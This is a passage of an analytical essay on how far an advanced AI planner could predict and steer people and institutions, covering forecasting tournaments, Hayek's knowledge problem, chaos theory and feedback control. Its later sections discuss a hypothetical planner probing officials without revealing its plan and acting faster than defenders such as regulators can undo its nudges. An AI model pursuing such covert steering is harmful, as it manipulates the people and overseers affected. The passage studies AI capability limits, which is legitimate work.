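Collecting more data about each family would help less than one might expect. The interviews did not reveal a short list of extra questions that would have made the predictions much better, because each family's story depended on something different. Adding thousands more details also means that fewer past cases resemble the one at hand. Even if each of the 12,942 features had only two possible values, there would be far more combinations than people who have ever lived.

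The challenge's results don't set a universal limit on prediction. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a 2025 reanalysis, points out that R² is hard to compare between outcomes, partly because some are much rarer than others. In the training data, 6 percent of families had been evicted and 23 percent had a parent in job training. Richer data can improve predictions. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that models reading essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments.

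Even weak predictions are useful to a planner that can choose among many targets. An R² of 0.19 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. By the earlier formula, picking the most promising of 1,000 candidates with that accuracy gains 1.4 standard deviations. A planner could use this to decide which of 1,000 local officials to approach, but it would gain nothing this way if its plan needed the consent of one particular minister.

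### Hits and retweets

People also influence each other, which can make a group's decision hard to predict even for someone who knows its members well. The best-known demonstration is the Music Lab experiment, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could play and download 48 songs by unknown bands. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers assigned everyone else at random to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

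All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads but ended up with different hits. The most popular songs in the group without download counts rarely did badly in these worlds, and the least popular rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others. When the researchers made the counts more influential by listing the songs in order of popularity, success became more unequal and less predictable.

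A hit therefore depended partly on who happened to arrive early and what they clicked. No survey of musical taste would have contained that information. A committee may behave similarly if the first speaker's doubts sway the rest. Simulating the meeting many times might correctly show that it approves the proposal 70 percent of the time without revealing whether the real meeting will approve it. *Predictive Analysis for Social Processes I* (2009) describes market crashes and regime collapses as social processes too, and recommends assessing whether an event is predictable before trying to predict it.

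Watts later worked on a much larger test with Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016). In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, they tried to predict how many retweets a link would get, using 852 million tweets by 51 million users. They trained their models on three weeks of tweets and tested them on the following week. Their best model reached an R² of 0.42 on the full data, and 0.48 on the tweets for which they had complete information. A model that used only how many retweets the same person's earlier tweets had received did almost as well as one that used all the features.

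Features of the content itself, such as its topic and the site it came from, were nearly useless for prediction, with an R² below 0.05. This is a problem for a planner because content is the easiest part of a message to change, while someone else's followers are hard to acquire. However, these models used only coarse facts about the content and could not process it as a language model can. Wording made a large difference in the headline tests in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, but those tests compared alternative headlines that the same site showed to similar readers.

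Martin and colleagues also simulated messages spreading through an artificial network of 7 million accounts, where they could give the predictor perfect knowledge. Predictions could then be much more accurate, but only when all the messages were about equally appealing. Slight differences in appeal, or small errors in the predictor's estimate of it, lowered the limit on accuracy considerably. They concluded that the limit on Twitter was probably not far above the accuracy they had achieved. That is plausible, though they accepted that new kinds of data or models might do better.

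An earlier Twitter study explained only about a third of the variation between individual tweets, yet its predictions for groups of similar tweets were almost exactly right on average. Such reliable odds may be enough for the moderate version of simulation dominance, but the strong version requires predicting what will happen to one particular message.

### Hayek's argument against central planning

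The economist Friedrich Hayek made a more general argument about missing information in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had proposed that a planning board could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek replied that no board could have the necessary facts, because millions of people each hold a few of them. Many of these facts concern "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which lorry will be travelling half empty tomorrow. People often can't put what they know into words, and their reports might be out of date by the time they reached the board.

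Some of this knowledge doesn't exist until people act. Ludwig von Mises, whose criticism of socialism had started the debate, argued that factories and machines could have no genuine market price unless private owners traded them. Similarly, an eBay shareholder may have no minimum price in mind until a real offer arrives, and may settle on one only after hearing what other shareholders think. Before then, Google could only estimate that price.

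In *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies Hayek's argument to AI. He argues that AI could not have predicted in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the 2008 election, or in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation. He attributes this to a lack of adequate data, not randomness. Too many factors shape such outcomes, and people's influence on each other makes them even harder to predict. He also gives the example of whether two people will fall in love, which may depend on their childhoods and on that morning's weather.

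According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, Sunstein also cites the Fragile Families Challenge and treats its models as only slightly better than chance. This slightly understates their success, because Salganik and colleagues compared them with a simple statistical model, not with chance. Sunstein concedes that an AI that knew "everything about everything" might predict even very complex events, and that a powerful AI with good data might give accurate probabilities for them.

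The second concession matters because a forecast can be useful without predicting the outcome. A forecaster in 2006 who gave Obama a 10 percent chance of winning would not have predicted his victory, but a campaign donor could have made good use of that number. Sunstein's argument is therefore strong against an AI that plans around a long chain of predicted events, but much weaker against one that acts on probabilities.

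Hayek's argument has a similar limitation. He was explaining why a planning board would do worse than a market, but a planner with an opponent only has to do better than that opponent. Neither side has the facts that nobody knows, but each usually knows a lot about itself that the other doesn't, which gives the FTC an advantage over Google in predicting what the FTC will do.

### Can AI bring dispersed knowledge together?

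Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI weakens Hayek's case. AI can turn local know-how into data that headquarters can copy, for example by learning from recordings of skilled employees at work, and it can process far more of that data than a human executive. Retail provides early examples. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart later connected its shops by satellite so central managers could decide what each one stocked.

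Their mathematical model compares a firm in which headquarters controls everything with one in which local managers control their own shops. Local control encourages managers to put effort into learning about their customers, since they can profit from it even without headquarters. Central control allows the shops to coordinate. With N managers, central control creates more value if

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

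λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, α is the share of that effort's value a manager could obtain alone, and K is the number of shops whose information headquarters can process. With 100 shops and an α of 0.2, if headquarters can keep track of only ten shops, coordination must make effort about 12 times as valuable to meet the condition. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, a factor of just over 1.2 is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central control can be better even when coordination adds less.

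The formula assumes that local knowledge can reach headquarters. If it can't, the model implies that decisions should stay local, as Hayek argued. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI may struggle with rare situations with little data, and that laws or people's preferences may keep some decisions local. They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. Zou (2025) is more sceptical, warning in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* that people may not report truthfully to an AI planner and may manipulate the measures it uses. For example, a shop manager has a reason to hide strong sales if they expect headquarters to respond by raising the sales target.

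Even if Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right, their argument mostly concerns knowledge inside an organisation, where mega-Sundar already had the most information. As institutions digitise more of their work, outsiders may be able to buy, subpoena or steal more of it, but the institution's own AI will normally have access first.

### AI in forecasting tournaments

Tournaments show how well AI systems forecast real events from incomplete information. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on a wide variety of events. It was the first AI to win, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

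Progress had been quick. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 cup. But that was one of Metaculus's own basic bots, while the recent leaders are usually specialised systems from start-ups. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of those start-ups, compares success in such tournaments to exhibition results and does not think it proves that AI has caught up with people.

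Metaculus also runs FutureEval, a more controlled comparison in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. Typical ones ask how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI will file to go public by a certain date. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals:

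| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero means a tie. For yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. A gap of 20 points is equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 50 percent when the professionals gave it 61 percent. A gap of 0.26 points is equivalent to 50 percent against 50.13 percent, and could easily have arisen by chance.

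The best individual forecasters were still human. Four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot in summer 2026, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, far worse than the ten best, so a planner can't match the best forecasters just by collecting as many forecasts as possible.

These results bear on a prediction that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that forecasts of such events have a lot of irreducible error and that human forecasters are already close to the limit of accuracy.

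Their prediction has held so far, since the professionals were still narrowly ahead in the last team comparison. But AI closed a gap of 20 points within about a year of their essay. FutureEval also includes many questions about business, technology and science, so it doesn't isolate the geopolitical questions they had in mind.

### A low ceiling or a stage on the way up

The scores so far fit two explanations of why AI forecasters have matched the best people. One is that nobody can do much better, which would leave AI little room to pull ahead. The other is that AI forecasters are still improving, in which case they could soon be far ahead.

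ForecastBench is another comparison of people and AI. The typical "superforecaster", a person with an exceptional forecasting record, scores 68.9, while the best AI system scores 68.8 and ordinary people average 62.8 (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Always answering 50 percent scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. The comparison is imperfect because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, and ForecastBench has to adjust for difficulty.

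A score of 100 may be impossible, so superforecasters may be closer to the highest achievable score than they look. The index is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If even someone with all the available evidence could be only 90 percent sure of each answer, B would be 0.09 and the maximum score would be 70, which superforecasters have almost reached. If the evidence could justify 98 percent certainty, the maximum would be 86. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the true maximum. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that tournaments can only rank forecasters against each other.

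Some evidence suggests that forecasts could be more accurate than those of the best humans. In spring 2026, the professionals did better than the bots on 64 percent of questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so the two teams must sometimes have disagreed considerably. When two equally good forecasters disagree, the average of their forecasts has a lower squared error than either. If superforecasters and an equally accurate AI typically differed by 20 percentage points, averaging their forecasts would raise the score from 68.9 to about 70.6. This improvement would be modest, but it would prove that neither had reached the highest achievable accuracy.

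De Neufville expects more progress because some of the AI systems' weaknesses look easy to fix. For example, they can't always read web pages that people can. He used to think that judgement from lived experience would give people a lasting advantage, but he now thinks people often rely on judgement because they don't have time for the detailed analysis that an AI can do.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* suggests that the room for improvement varies by type of question. By July 2026, 17 submissions ranked above superforecasters in preliminary results on questions about data series such as share prices. Looking up large amounts of data helps with such questions. On questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which more often concern one-off events, only Cassi AI's system and one anonymous entry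 ranked above superforecasters.

Even those entries had help, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for such questions (Dominus 2026, *The Copier Line*). None of the 527 forecasters it had tested by August had reliably beaten that price. Hayek would have expected this, since he thought of prices as a way to combine what many people know. A planner with a secret strategy has no such price to start from, because nobody is betting on, for example, how the FTC will respond to a secret bid.

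The tournaments also rarely test unprecedented events or long horizons. Most FutureEval questions resolve within a few months, but mega-Sundar wanted a three-year forecast. An AI that matches the best human forecasters can also be wrong when they are. Earlier in 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI soon did. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, cites this as one of many cases in which both groups underestimated AI progress.

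### Forecasting the effect of an action

Forecasters in a tournament predict what will happen, but a planner needs to know what would happen if it did one thing instead of another. "Will the ministry approve the mine?" is a plain forecasting question. "If the company runs a public campaign, will the ministry approve the mine?" is a conditional one, but the answer still doesn't quite tell the planner what difference the campaign would make.

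Past records can mislead here as they could with concessions to the FTC, which companies may offer mainly when they expect a lawsuit. Suppose that half of all ministers are friendly to mining and half are hostile, and that companies mostly run public campaigns when they face a hostile one:

| Minister | Companies that campaign | Approval without a campaign | Approval with a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
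| Friendly | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| Hostile | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| All cases | 50% | 66% | 34% |

A campaign raises the chance of approval by ten percentage points with either kind of minister, but across all cases, companies that campaign succeed about half as often as those that don't. A forecaster could correctly put the chance of approval at 34 percent given that a company campaigns, but a planner that treated this number as the effect of campaigning would decide not to campaign when it should.

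Alexander explains that a forecaster can get closer to the causal answer by making separate forecasts for each combination of background conditions. In the example, separate forecasts for friendly and hostile ministers would be enough. Ten yes-or-no conditions would need 1,024 forecasts, which would exhaust a human team, but an AI could make them easily. The planner still has to know which conditions matter and find out which of them hold. If the minister's attitude is secret, the planner has to guess which forecast applies, even if both are perfect.

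AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on plain ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025. The experts Alexander interviewed thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions in November 2026, and they would not guess how it compared with an average smart person.

Causal forecasts are even harder to check, because nobody can observe what the ministry would have done otherwise. So the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play on many times from the same point to see the effect of that decision. This could show how much less accurate AI is at causal forecasts than at plain ones, though it will be hard to tell whether the gap is the same for real governments.

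### Gathering information

A planner can search for facts it lacks, and AI is already good at this. De Neufville describes a forecasting agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. He estimates that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. GreeneiBot2 won the spring 2026 FutureEval tournament. Its maker says it searches news and the web with several tools at once before it forecasts, but Metaculus cautions that this may not be why it won.

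Public documents would give the mining company only some of the information it needs. To learn who will chair the meeting, it might have to call the ministry, hire a former official or pay a local consultant. To learn what officials think of a concession, it could mention the idea informally and see how they respond. An AI could run thousands of such inquiries in parallel and use its simulations to work out which answers would change its plan. In the earlier example, the company should pay up to $3 million to learn the chair's name, and nothing for a fact that wouldn't change its application.

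Asking officials questions takes time and can reveal the plan. Officials may refuse to answer, or lie, and a ministry that gets many oddly specific questions about one river may send an inspector there. Some answers also don't exist yet. A deputy who hasn't read an application can't say how the meeting about it will go, and may honestly predict a decision that changes when a colleague objects.

The company can sometimes make a missing fact irrelevant instead. It could design an application that both deputies would accept, or ask for a date when the friendlier one is sure to be chairing. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom Harford quotes, makes the underlying point that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. A planner who can force people to act needs fewer predictions, but a mining company applying for a licence does not have that power.

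## Chaos, and whether feedback can replace long forecasts

Even a planner that had gathered every available fact would know many of them only approximately. Small errors often do little harm. If a mining company's estimate of a river's width is off by one percent, its estimate of a bridge's cost will be off by a similar amount. But in a chaotic system, errors grow exponentially, so even a tiny one can soon make a forecast worthless. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson argue that this limits some abilities, however intelligent the planner is. Their critics reply that a planner can steer a system without predicting it far ahead.

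### The prediction horizon

Suppose a planner's estimate of the starting state is off by a small amount, δ₀. In a chaotic system, the error after a time t is about

δ(t) = δ₀ × e^(λt)

Here e is the constant 2.718, and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast errors grow. Call the largest error the planner can tolerate Δ. The forecast stops being useful at the time T when δ₀ × e^(λT) equals Δ. Dividing both sides by δ₀ and taking natural logarithms (ln) gives

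T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ / δ₀)

T is the prediction horizon. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of e.

Because of the logarithm, looking further ahead requires far more precise measurements. Suppose errors double every day and the planner can tolerate an error 1,000 times as large as its initial error. Its horizon is then about ten days. Extending the horizon to twenty days requires initial measurements 1,000 times as precise, and extending it to thirty requires another thousandfold improvement.

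The formula assumes that λ stays constant and that the planner's model is perfect. A flawed model adds new errors at every step, which shortens the horizon further.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, illustrates the problem with a simplified pinball table. Three round disks, each with radius R = 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. The ball bounces from disk to disk without friction, and the player wants to keep it between the disks for as long as possible.

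Imagine two balls travelling side by side, a tiny distance d apart. They hit a disk at slightly different points on its curved edge, so they bounce off in slightly different directions. The angle of the surface differs by at least d/R between the two points, and the bounce doubles this difference. By the time the balls have travelled the distance L to the next disk, the gap between them is at least

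(2L / R) × d = (2 × 5 / 2) × d = 5d

The gap therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce, so λ is about ln 5, or 1.61, per bounce. If the player knows the ball's starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the error after 12 bounces is 5¹² times as large, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one of the two balls could hit the middle of a disk that the other misses.

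The table shows the horizon for a tolerance of 2 cm:

| Precision of the starting position | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 bounces |
| 1 micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) | 6.2 bounces |
| Width of an atom | 11.9 bounces |

The measurement in the last row is a million times as precise as the one in the first, but it extends the forecast by fewer than nine bounces (ln 1,000,000 / ln 5 = 8.6).

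Extra computing doesn't extend the forecast once measurement is the limit. Each bounce is a simple geometry problem, and a cheap laptop can calculate with more digits than any camera could supply. A planner that ran a billion rollouts from slightly different starting positions would get an accurate picture of all the places the ball might go, but it still couldn't predict which one this ball would reach.

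Heninger's limit of 12 bounces for any intelligence seems too strict. It is based partly on the fact that quantum mechanics prevents anyone from knowing both the ball's position and its velocity exactly. But for an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, quantum uncertainty alone would permit a precision roughly ten million times finer than an atom. It is hard to see how anyone could achieve this with surfaces made of vibrating atoms. The correction makes little difference anyway, because even that precision would add only about ten bounces.

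### How far ahead weather forecasts reach

Weather is a familiar chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson say weather simulations are useful for up to about ten days, after which historical averages for the same place give better predictions.

This is still roughly right for everyday forecasting. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models that rival the best physics-based ones give useful forecasts about nine days ahead. By convention, a forecast counts as useful if its predicted departures from normal weather correlate with the real ones at 0.6 or higher.

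The theoretical limit is less certain. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the traditional figure of two weeks to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere. A more recent study estimated that cutting today's initial errors by 90% would extend useful forecasts to about 15 days outside the tropics. Other simulations put the limit at 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

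Vonich and Hakim challenged these limits with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They adjusted the starting conditions of each forecast for 2020 until it matched what happened as closely as possible. The adjustments cut the average error ten days ahead by 86 percent, and the best set of forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days.

No forecaster could have done this at the time, because the method requires knowing the weather it predicts. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's flaws. The same adjusted starting conditions reduced another model's error four days ahead by only 21 percent (Pangu-Weather), compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. The atmosphere may be predictable further ahead than meteorologists thought, but so far this doesn't help anyone forecast next month's weather.

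In other respects, weather may be even harder to predict than the horizon formula implies. Errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large features and then spread to the large ones. As forecasters measure finer details, the remaining errors grow faster, so each improvement extends the horizon by less than the one before. If the first halving of the error added a day to the horizon, and each later halving added half as much as the one before, then an infinite number of halvings would add only two days. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect. Vonich and Hakim suspect that it matters less for large weather patterns than most of their colleagues believe.

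Leaving out small features can improve a forecast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained AI models on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. The models trained on all the variables at the finest time step behaved more like the real system, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of models trained on only the slow variables at longer intervals. The researchers found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that advances one hour at a time gave them for only 2.0 days. The hourly version also takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add error, and this may explain part of the difference.

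A planner that predicts people may face a similar choice. AI Impacts suggests that simple rules of thumb might predict people's behavior more accurately than a detailed simulation of their neurons, except over very short periods. If so, mega-Sundar might predict next month's vote better from a commissioner's past votes than from a perfect brain scan.

### Chaos in brains and societies

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews evidence of chaos at every scale from molecules to societies. The clearest results come from small parts of nervous systems. If a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, for example, the neurons in a retina respond to every flash in the same way. Above nine flashes a second, the pattern repeats every two flashes, and above 12 it repeats every four. Above 15, the response is chaotic. Neurons in the part of a rabbit's brain that processes smells normally fire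 chaotically, but fire in a regular pattern when the rabbit recognises a smell.

The evidence about whole brains is harder to interpret. Each electrode on the scalp records millions of neurons at once, and researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or some kind of noise. Epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, and uncertainty about them doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At 0.4 seconds per doubling, measuring the brain a billion times more precisely would extend a forecast of its activity by only 12 seconds.

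Heninger and Johnson conclude that even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second, at least in whatever brain activity is chaotic. This would be a serious problem for a planner that tried to script a conversation word for word by emulating the other person.

But unpredictable neurons don't necessarily make behaviour unpredictable. Nobody has shown that chaos carries tiny fluctuations from atoms to neurons to decisions. If the fluctuations average out along the way, they won't affect what a person does, just as the chaotic motion of air molecules doesn't prevent anyone from predicting the temperature of a room. People's behaviour is also often stable for much longer than a second. In the interview study by Park and colleagues, participants gave the same answers to about 80 percent of survey questions two weeks later.

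There is less evidence about societies. Traffic flow can vary chaotically, and some studies have reported chaos in financial markets. Heninger is sceptical of the market studies, because traders who discovered a pattern would exploit it until it disappeared. Historians disagree about whether one person's actions can change the course of history, and Heninger leaves the question open. Without a measured Lyapunov exponent for something like a merger review or an election campaign, we can't use the horizon formula to calculate how far ahead a planner could predict one.

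### Players who never settle down

Mathematical models of games give a more direct reason to expect chaos when people respond to each other. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, modelled two players who play rock-paper-scissors repeatedly, each gradually shifting towards moves that have scored well. Their strategies can keep changing chaotically instead of settling into playing all three moves equally often, where neither player could do better by changing.

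From other starting points, the strategies follow regular paths. *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) explains that the regular and chaotic paths are so finely interwoven that nobody can tell in advance which kind a given starting point will produce. Sato and colleagues also studied a version in which one player's gains don't exactly match the other's losses, and found that the chaos was only temporary.

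Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, applied the same idea to games with 50 possible moves and random payoffs. In their model, a player chooses move i with probability

xᵢ = e^(βQᵢ) / Σ e^(βQₖ)

Qᵢ is the move's "attraction", a running score of how well it does against the opponent's strategy, and the sum covers all 50 moves. After each round, every attraction shrinks by a fraction α, and the player adds the move's latest payoff to it. Players with a large β strongly favour the moves with the highest attractions, and players with a large α quickly forget old results.

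The players tended to settle down when their interests were almost directly opposed and their memories were short. When their payoffs were unrelated and their memories were long, their strategies often kept changing chaotically. A move might be popular briefly and then almost disappear for a long time. Some of this chaos involved so many independent variables that it was practically indistinguishable from chance. Galla and Farmer argue that an observer could learn to predict simpler chaos by looking for similar moments in the past, but no reasonable amount of data would be enough for the most complicated kind.

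Chaos becomes more common as players are added. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) finds it almost everywhere in large groups that learn in this way. According to *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017), chaos may occur even when two players have only two moves each. The paper also describes models in which rational, perfectly informed players do no better than less sophisticated ones.

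A contested merger involves several parties whose interests are only partly opposed, so these results are a warning to mega-Sundar. However, the models assume that everyone follows the same simple learning rule in a game that repeats many times. Galla and Farmer compared their model with experiments and concluded that real people might learn at rates that produce chaos, but the people in those experiments had only a few moves to choose from. Institutions also have laws and established procedures that keep their behaviour steady, whereas the simulated players can drift to any strategy.

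### Does intelligence saturate?

In a 2016 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued more broadly that uncertainty would make intelligence saturate instead of growing without limit. He defined intelligence as the use of information to make decisions that save energy in pursuit of a task. Such decisions require predictions, and because the world is too complicated to simulate exactly, a system has to use a simplified model. The errors from simplifying build up as the system looks further ahead. Reducing them takes exponentially more computing, so at some point additional computing power is almost useless.

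He compared intelligence to precision in manufacturing. Engineers used machine tools to make more precise machine tools, and soon far exceeded the precision of human hands. But physical limits prevent any machine from making parts with infinite precision.

Lawrence agreed with Bostrom that the limit for intelligence was probably a long way beyond the human level, and the comparison doesn't imply otherwise. He also thought that computers might already predict people's behaviour better than people do, by processing enormous amounts of personal data. His argument is strongest against the idea of a machine that pursues a single plan with complete confidence. In his view, an intelligent system facing great uncertainty would often wait until it knew more.

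Limits on prediction are also easy to misjudge. One older estimate implied that forecasting the weather by learning from past records would take about 10³⁰ years of data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that AI weather models do it with about 40 years. The estimate assumed that forecasters would search the records for a day almost identical to today, whereas neural networks learn general patterns from many different days.

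### Planning without detailed predictions

Critics object that the argument from chaos would also rule out human planning. People can't predict chaotic systems either, but they still grow crops, run airlines and play pinball well. If people can plan despite chaos, much better planners could be possible too. To rule that out, one would have to argue that people have already discovered nearly all the useful regularities in the world, which is hard to reconcile with expecting science to keep progressing.

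However, Heninger and Johnson claim only that some abilities have ceilings and that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns where chaos is important. They don't say that chaos rules out superhuman planning, and they even doubt Barak and Edelman's conclusion that people with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

Another reply is that the statistics of a chaotic system can be predictable even when the details are not. Nobody knows whether it will rain in London on 14 July next year, but anyone with old weather records can estimate the probability, which is enough to price insurance for an outdoor concert. A planner can likewise choose between proposals by their odds of passing a committee.

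This doesn't work for every chaotic system. As *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains, the probabilities sometimes change unpredictably, and some systems can settle into very different patterns of behaviour depending on how they start. For example, a regulator might alternate between lenient and strict periods. A planner that learned the odds during a lenient period would misjudge the next strict one until it noticed the change.

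Planners can also avoid chaos. A professional pinball player catches the ball with a flipper, then carefully aims it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. Heninger describes this strategy, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that a player who can't foresee the ball's path can't reliably succeed. Skilled players perform consistently well because they keep the ball in the predictable parts of the table.

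A planner can do something similar with people. It might negotiate with one owner instead of starting a public bidding war, or choose an agency with strict procedures and deadlines over one that decides case by case. Heninger and Johnson expect that any intelligent planner would tend to make its surroundings less chaotic, because that makes plans easier to design. They compare this to planned forests and cities, which tend to be simpler than unplanned ones.

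### Prediction and control

Gwern Branwen has written the most detailed reply to the pinball example. He mainly argues that predicting a system and controlling it are different tasks. The number of bounces after which a ball becomes unpredictable is a poor guide to how well someone can play, because good players don't leave the ball to bounce on its own. According to Branwen, professionals can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they are exhausted.

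He argues that speed, forecast quality and power can substitute for one another. A controller that reacts very quickly can manage with crude forecasts and weak interventions. In a fusion reactor, the extremely hot gas would escape within milliseconds if nothing held it in place, and the systems that control it are fast but not especially sophisticated. A robot with a high-speed camera can win at rock-paper-scissors without understanding its opponent, because it picks the winning move as the person's hand begins to change shape. A controller with enough power needs even less foresight. A strong magnet, for example, can drag a steel ball wherever the player wants it.

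There may also be many points at which to intervene. People who want to reduce hurricane damage could try to break up storms as they form, or steer them later. They could also change taxes and insurance rules decades in advance so that fewer people build houses on the coast, which would not require a forecast of any particular storm.

The horizon formula shows how much feedback can help. Suppose a pinball player can measure and correct the ball's position to within one micrometre, and has to keep it within one centimetre of a planned path. The horizon is

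T = ln(10,000) / ln 5 = 5.7 bounces

The error is 3.1 millimetres after five bounces and 1.6 centimetres after six. If the player returns the ball to within a micrometre of the planned path after every fifth bounce, the error never exceeds 3.1 millimetres, and the ball can stay on course indefinitely.

For 100 bounces, this takes 19 corrections. Planning the same path without corrections would require placing the ball to within about 10⁻⁷² metres at the start, which is impossible.

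More frequent corrections also make precise measurement less important:

| Bounces between corrections | Precision needed to stay within 1 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 millimetres |
| 2 | 0.4 millimetres |
| 5 | 3.2 micrometres |
| 10 | 1 nanometre, about ten atoms wide |
| 15 | Less than a hundredth of an atom's width |

A player who can correct the ball after every bounce needs only a ruler to measure its position, but if the player can act only after every 15th bounce, no instrument is precise enough.

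AI Impacts agrees that people might be controllable even if they are unpredictable, but only if the controller can act faster than the errors grow and its actions can cancel whatever is disturbing the system. If the disturbances are atomic fluctuations inside someone's brain, complete control would require extremely precise inputs inside the brain more than once a second. Most planners don't need complete control. A salesperson who wants a signature doesn't care exactly what the customer is thinking at every moment, and can deal with each objection as it comes up.

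### When a long forecast is worth having

Feedback is most useful to a planner that can change course easily. Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, used a mathematical model of someone who keeps adjusting to a changing environment to study how the ability to adjust affects the value of forecasts. They found that good short-term predictions can matter much more than good long-term ones, even if adjusting is difficult and the distant future is important and very uncertain. Millner's advice, in a summary by the American Economic Association, is to "keep conscious of the fact that you can always adjust".

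The value of a long forecast therefore depends on how much it costs to undo a decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that buying eBay is equally likely to earn Google $10 billion, if the next government leaves the company alone, or lose it $6 billion, if the government breaks the company up. If Google can't undo the purchase, buying eBay is worth $2 billion on average. A perfect forecast would raise this to $5 billion, because Google would buy eBay only if the government was going to leave the company alone. A forecast is therefore worth at most $3 billion.

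Now suppose that Google could resell eBay as soon as the new government announced its policy, for a total loss of $1 billion. Buying without a forecast would then be worth $4.5 billion on average, and a perfect forecast would add only $0.5 billion. If reselling meant a loss of $5 billion, the forecast would add $2.5 billion. Long forecasts therefore help planners most when their decisions are hard to reverse.

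### Where feedback fails

The pinball player succeeds by seeing the ball in time, moving it, and correcting small mistakes before they become serious. A planner that deals with people may not be able to do all three.

Information about people often arrives late. Suppose the player's camera takes three bounces to report the ball's position. The report is accurate to within a micrometre for when the picture was taken, but by the time it arrives, the uncertainty has grown to an eighth of a millimetre. After another five bounces it would be 39 centimetres. To stay within one centimetre, the player has to make a correction every two bounces instead of every five. In a merger, the delays can be much longer. If commissioners discuss a bid in private for three months, Google may learn about their main concern only when they announce a lawsuit.

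A planner may also have no way to act on what it learns. In the tone-of-voice story, the AI can talk to only one person. Once that person leaves the room, the AI can't see what happens next or respond to it, so the rest of the plan is open-loop.

People, unlike a pinball, also try to undo a planner's corrections. The FTC, for example, employs people to notice what companies are doing and respond. If defenders check often enough, they can reverse small nudges before the effects grow, so a planner steering a chaotic system has to act faster than they do.

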